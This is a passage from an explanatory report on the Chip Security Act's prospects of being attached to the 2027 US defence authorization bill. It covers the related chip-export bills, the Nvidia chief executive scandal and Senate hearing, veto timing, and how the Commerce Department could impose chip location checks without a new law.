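Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and Huizenga introduced the House version a week later. Most bills get no further than introduction. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a smaller bill attached to it gets a vote that it might never get on its own.

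To attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense authorization bill, its sponsors have to win over the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees, who negotiate the final text. This year they are Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. Lobby groups also write to these four, as business leaders did in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

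Huizenga first tried this route in late August 2025 with an amendment to the 2026 defence bill, but the final law didn't include it. Negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act that year, although the Senate had passed it, so passing one chamber doesn't guarantee that a measure will become law.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. It approved 19 other measures at the same meeting. Members had several reasons to agree on the chip bill. Prosecutors had just announced the Super Micro charges, and the new text let the Commerce Department choose how to check on chips. Republicans could also present the bill as the president's policy. Huizenga said in the committee's announcement that it "directly supports" the administration's AI Action Plan. It is unclear from the vote how many of the 42 would have supported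 the stricter text that Cotton and Huizenga had introduced.

Huizenga's second attempt was the amendment of 28 June 2026 to H.R. 8800, the House defence bill for 2027. Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote, because members could offer only those the House Rules Committee had listed for the bill, mostly with ten minutes of debate each. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee could also group listed amendments into a single vote, which is how the House usually handles uncontroversial ones.

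It isn't clear whether Huizenga's amendment got onto the list. Later news reports suggest that the House didn't adopt it, because they describe the sponsors as trying to get the Chip Security Act into the Senate's bill and don't mention it being in the House's. This evidence is indirect, but the House's amendment records would show what happened.

The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. The bill authorises a record $1.15 trillion in military spending, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). With so little Democratic support, it had no realistic chance in the Senate, where ending debate normally takes 60 votes and Republicans hold fewer than 60 seats. The negotiators therefore had to write a compromise that some Democrats would accept, which gave senators a second chance to add the chip bills.

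### Three chip bills in the Senate

In mid-July, news reports said that the Senate would add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to its own defence bill. Within days, Liu Chang, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

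The sponsors were relying on the manager's amendment to add their bills to the defence bill, but the Senate still had to adopt it. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that AI OVERWATCH had been part of the defence bill since July, which seems premature. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate hadn't passed one. A month later, Newsroom America described all three chip bills as "under consideration".

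The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would affect suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Their governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with America's. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the ban to let them ask for US permission.

The Chip Security Act may change too. Faisal says the bill would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, the final text still lets Commerce accept something other than a location check, as the House versions do.

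Combining the bills has helped the Chip Security Act so far. Senators who mainly want to stop sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips and senators who care most about smuggling both have a reason to vote for the whole package. But an objection to any one of the bills can hold up the other two. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, so it has far more to lose from the MATCH Act than Nvidia has from location checks. If negotiators had to drop something at the last minute, the Chip Security Act would probably be the easiest to keep, because it doesn't ban any sales.

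#### Opposition from the White House and the companies

The White House opposed all three bills in August. In late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the defence bill's chip provisions, according to Mills.

China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Trump that month, and Democrats worried about what Trump might concede. On 23 September Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference on the meeting (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Warren also pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in the negotiations.

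A law would limit what a president could trade away. Trump can loosen the current policy on chip sales to China by having the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publish a new rule, but he couldn't use a rule to loosen a ban that Congress had written into AI OVERWATCH. The Chip Security Act would constrain him less, because the June amendment leaves so much for the Commerce Department to decide.

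### The Nvidia affair

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after news of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that federal prosecutors are investigating over missing chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) calls the former executive a "suspected Chinese spy", which is an allegation. The relationship is not evidence that anyone smuggled chips.

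On the day Huang stepped down, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Johnson's view matters because the Speaker largely decides what reaches the House floor.

By the end of November Huang was back in charge of Nvidia. Trump had vouched for him, which brought new calls from both parties for tighter limits (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China interviewed Huang on 1 December. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee.

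Scott gave his approval for the chip bills shortly before he opened that hearing. In his opening statement, he said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". He said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

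Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". She accused him of lying to the public and investors about sales to China. Huang says Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them.

The most useful part of the hearing for the Chip Security Act was Huang's admission that smuggling happens and that Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software, could help detect it. Opponents of the bill can still argue that a legal mandate is unnecessary, but they will find it harder to claim that smuggling doesn't happen or can't be detected.

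Huang's position on legislation is less clear. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent millions lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

Scott and Warren both want to track chips, but they describe the purpose slightly differently. Warren told the hearing that exported chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". In his Fox News interview, Scott said tracking equipment should help identify where chips are used and by which companies. Pings alone can't do that, so Commerce would also have to keep the bill's optional register of chips and users. Scott then accused Megaspeed of helping to smuggle chips, which nobody has proved.

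### The remaining steps

Once the negotiators publish their text, both chambers can vote and the president can sign it quickly. Last year they published the text on 7 December and Trump signed it on the 18th. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that this year's text could appear "as soon as this week".

The biggest risk is that someone removes the chip bills before publication, as happened to the GAIN AI Act. But their prospects are better than they were a year ago. House and Senate leaders have agreed to include the bills, and so has Scott, who chairs the committee responsible for export controls. Political Wire, quoting Politico, called his endorsement "significant". He could still change his mind, but that would be embarrassing after the hearing.

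Trump could also veto the bill. In December 2020 he vetoed a defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021 with the required two-thirds majority in each chamber. But an override takes time. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress adjourns for good within those ten days, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. By this count, a bill that reached Trump after about 22 December could be lost that way.

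A veto over location checks alone seems unlikely. Trump would have to reject a year's defence policy to stop something that his AI Action Plan recommended exploring, and the June amendment would let his Commerce Secretary shape the rules. The White House has stronger reasons to object to AI OVERWATCH, which restricts sales the president has approved. Marketplace says he may have to bargain with Congress over chip limits. If he does, he is more likely to do it before the text comes out than after both chambers have voted.

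Senators can press the administration again on 17 December, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Banking Committee. According to a headline on the site that published Faisal's article, senators have voted to subpoena him if he doesn't turn up. Scott also wants to hear from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Another Political Wire headline, from 3 December, says Cotton will push for an investigation of Nvidia "even if it implicates Trump". So Cotton may be less close to the administration on this subject than his letters to Lutnick suggest.

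If the bill passes, the House versions would give Commerce up to a year to require the checks. Rehman thinks the deadlines are far too long and that it is probably too late to change them, but points out that they are only upper limits. Supporters could therefore press Commerce to move faster once the bill has passed.

### What Commerce could do without a new law

The Commerce Department can act without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the department work with White House offices and the industry to explore using new or existing location-verification features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The recommendation set no deadline and put no obligation on Nvidia or its customers.

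Cotton and Huizenga tried to speed this up in March 2026 by asking Lutnick to start on parts of their bill immediately. It isn't clear whether he replied. BIS has since tightened its rules, most recently in November, but has not required location checks.

BIS could probably require location checks under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It already attaches conditions to licences, such as the laboratory tests for H200s going to China. It could announce, for example, that it will approve applications for Malaysia only if the buyer's chips respond to regular location checks, or that it will approve them faster if they do.

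A licence condition would be quicker than the Chip Security Act, because BIS can skip the usual comment period, and it might even be stricter. An American cloud company that could satisfy the June amendment with a signed statement might have to answer pings to get its licence. But a licence condition doesn't apply to sales that need no licence, and BIS can drop it as easily as it introduced it, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

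Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which is a third way to get location checks. It has the same weakness, because Nvidia can reverse the decision.

| | Chip Security Act (June 2026 amendment) | Condition on BIS licences | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Controlled data-centre chips sent to any foreign country | Chips whose export needs a licence | Nvidia chips at neoclouds outside the United States |
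| Start | Within a year of becoming law | As soon as BIS chooses | Announced on 30 November 2026 |
| Who can end it | Congress, or Commerce through a waiver | BIS | Nvidia |

If the act passes, Commerce could still use licence conditions in the meantime. For instance, it could try location checks in Malaysia in 2027 and use the results in the report to Congress that the June amendment requires.

### If Congress runs out of time

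If the defence bill passes without the Chip Security Act, or doesn't pass by 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Someone must reintroduce the bill in each chamber under a new number, and the 21 senators who co-sponsored Cotton's version will have to sign on again. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42–0 vote won't carry over, but the sponsors can reuse the text.

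The bill would probably have an easier start than it did in 2025. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee, although the new Senate must first assign committee posts. As chair, she could schedule the hearing and vote that Cotton's bill never got. Scott, the outgoing chairman, now supports the bill too, so it might win broad approval in committee. Brian Mast would no longer chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but its Democrats also voted for the bill.

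Getting the bill signed might be harder. Trump will still be president, and vetoing a separate chip bill would hurt him much less politically than vetoing the defence bill. The sponsors could wait for the next defence bill, but Congress usually finishes that in December. If the chip bill became law in December 2027 with the June amendment's deadlines, Commerce's rule wouldn't be due until the end of 2028, a year later than if Congress acts now.

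A new bill might also be stricter. Warren would have more influence over the text than she had as a co-sponsor, and she has little confidence in the Commerce Department. She could try to restore the original bill's requirement for location verification on every chip, or make reporting failed checks mandatory. If she did either, the industry might openly oppose the bill again, and some of the Republicans who accepted the looser version might withdraw their support.

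Whatever happens this month, Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House version, plans a further-reaching bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which would make chips smuggled into China much less useful.

Foster's bill is much less likely to pass soon. Nvidia's objections to kill switches would fully apply to it, and foreign buyers would have more reason to worry about it than about a location check. Foster would also need allies on the Foreign Affairs Committee to get a vote, because that committee handles export controls and he sits on the House science committee. If the Chip Security Act has become law by then, he could wait for Commerce's first report on which checks work and base his bill on it. If it hasn't, his colleagues will have to choose between reviving a bill that most of them already accept and starting a more difficult debate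 over who may switch a chip on.
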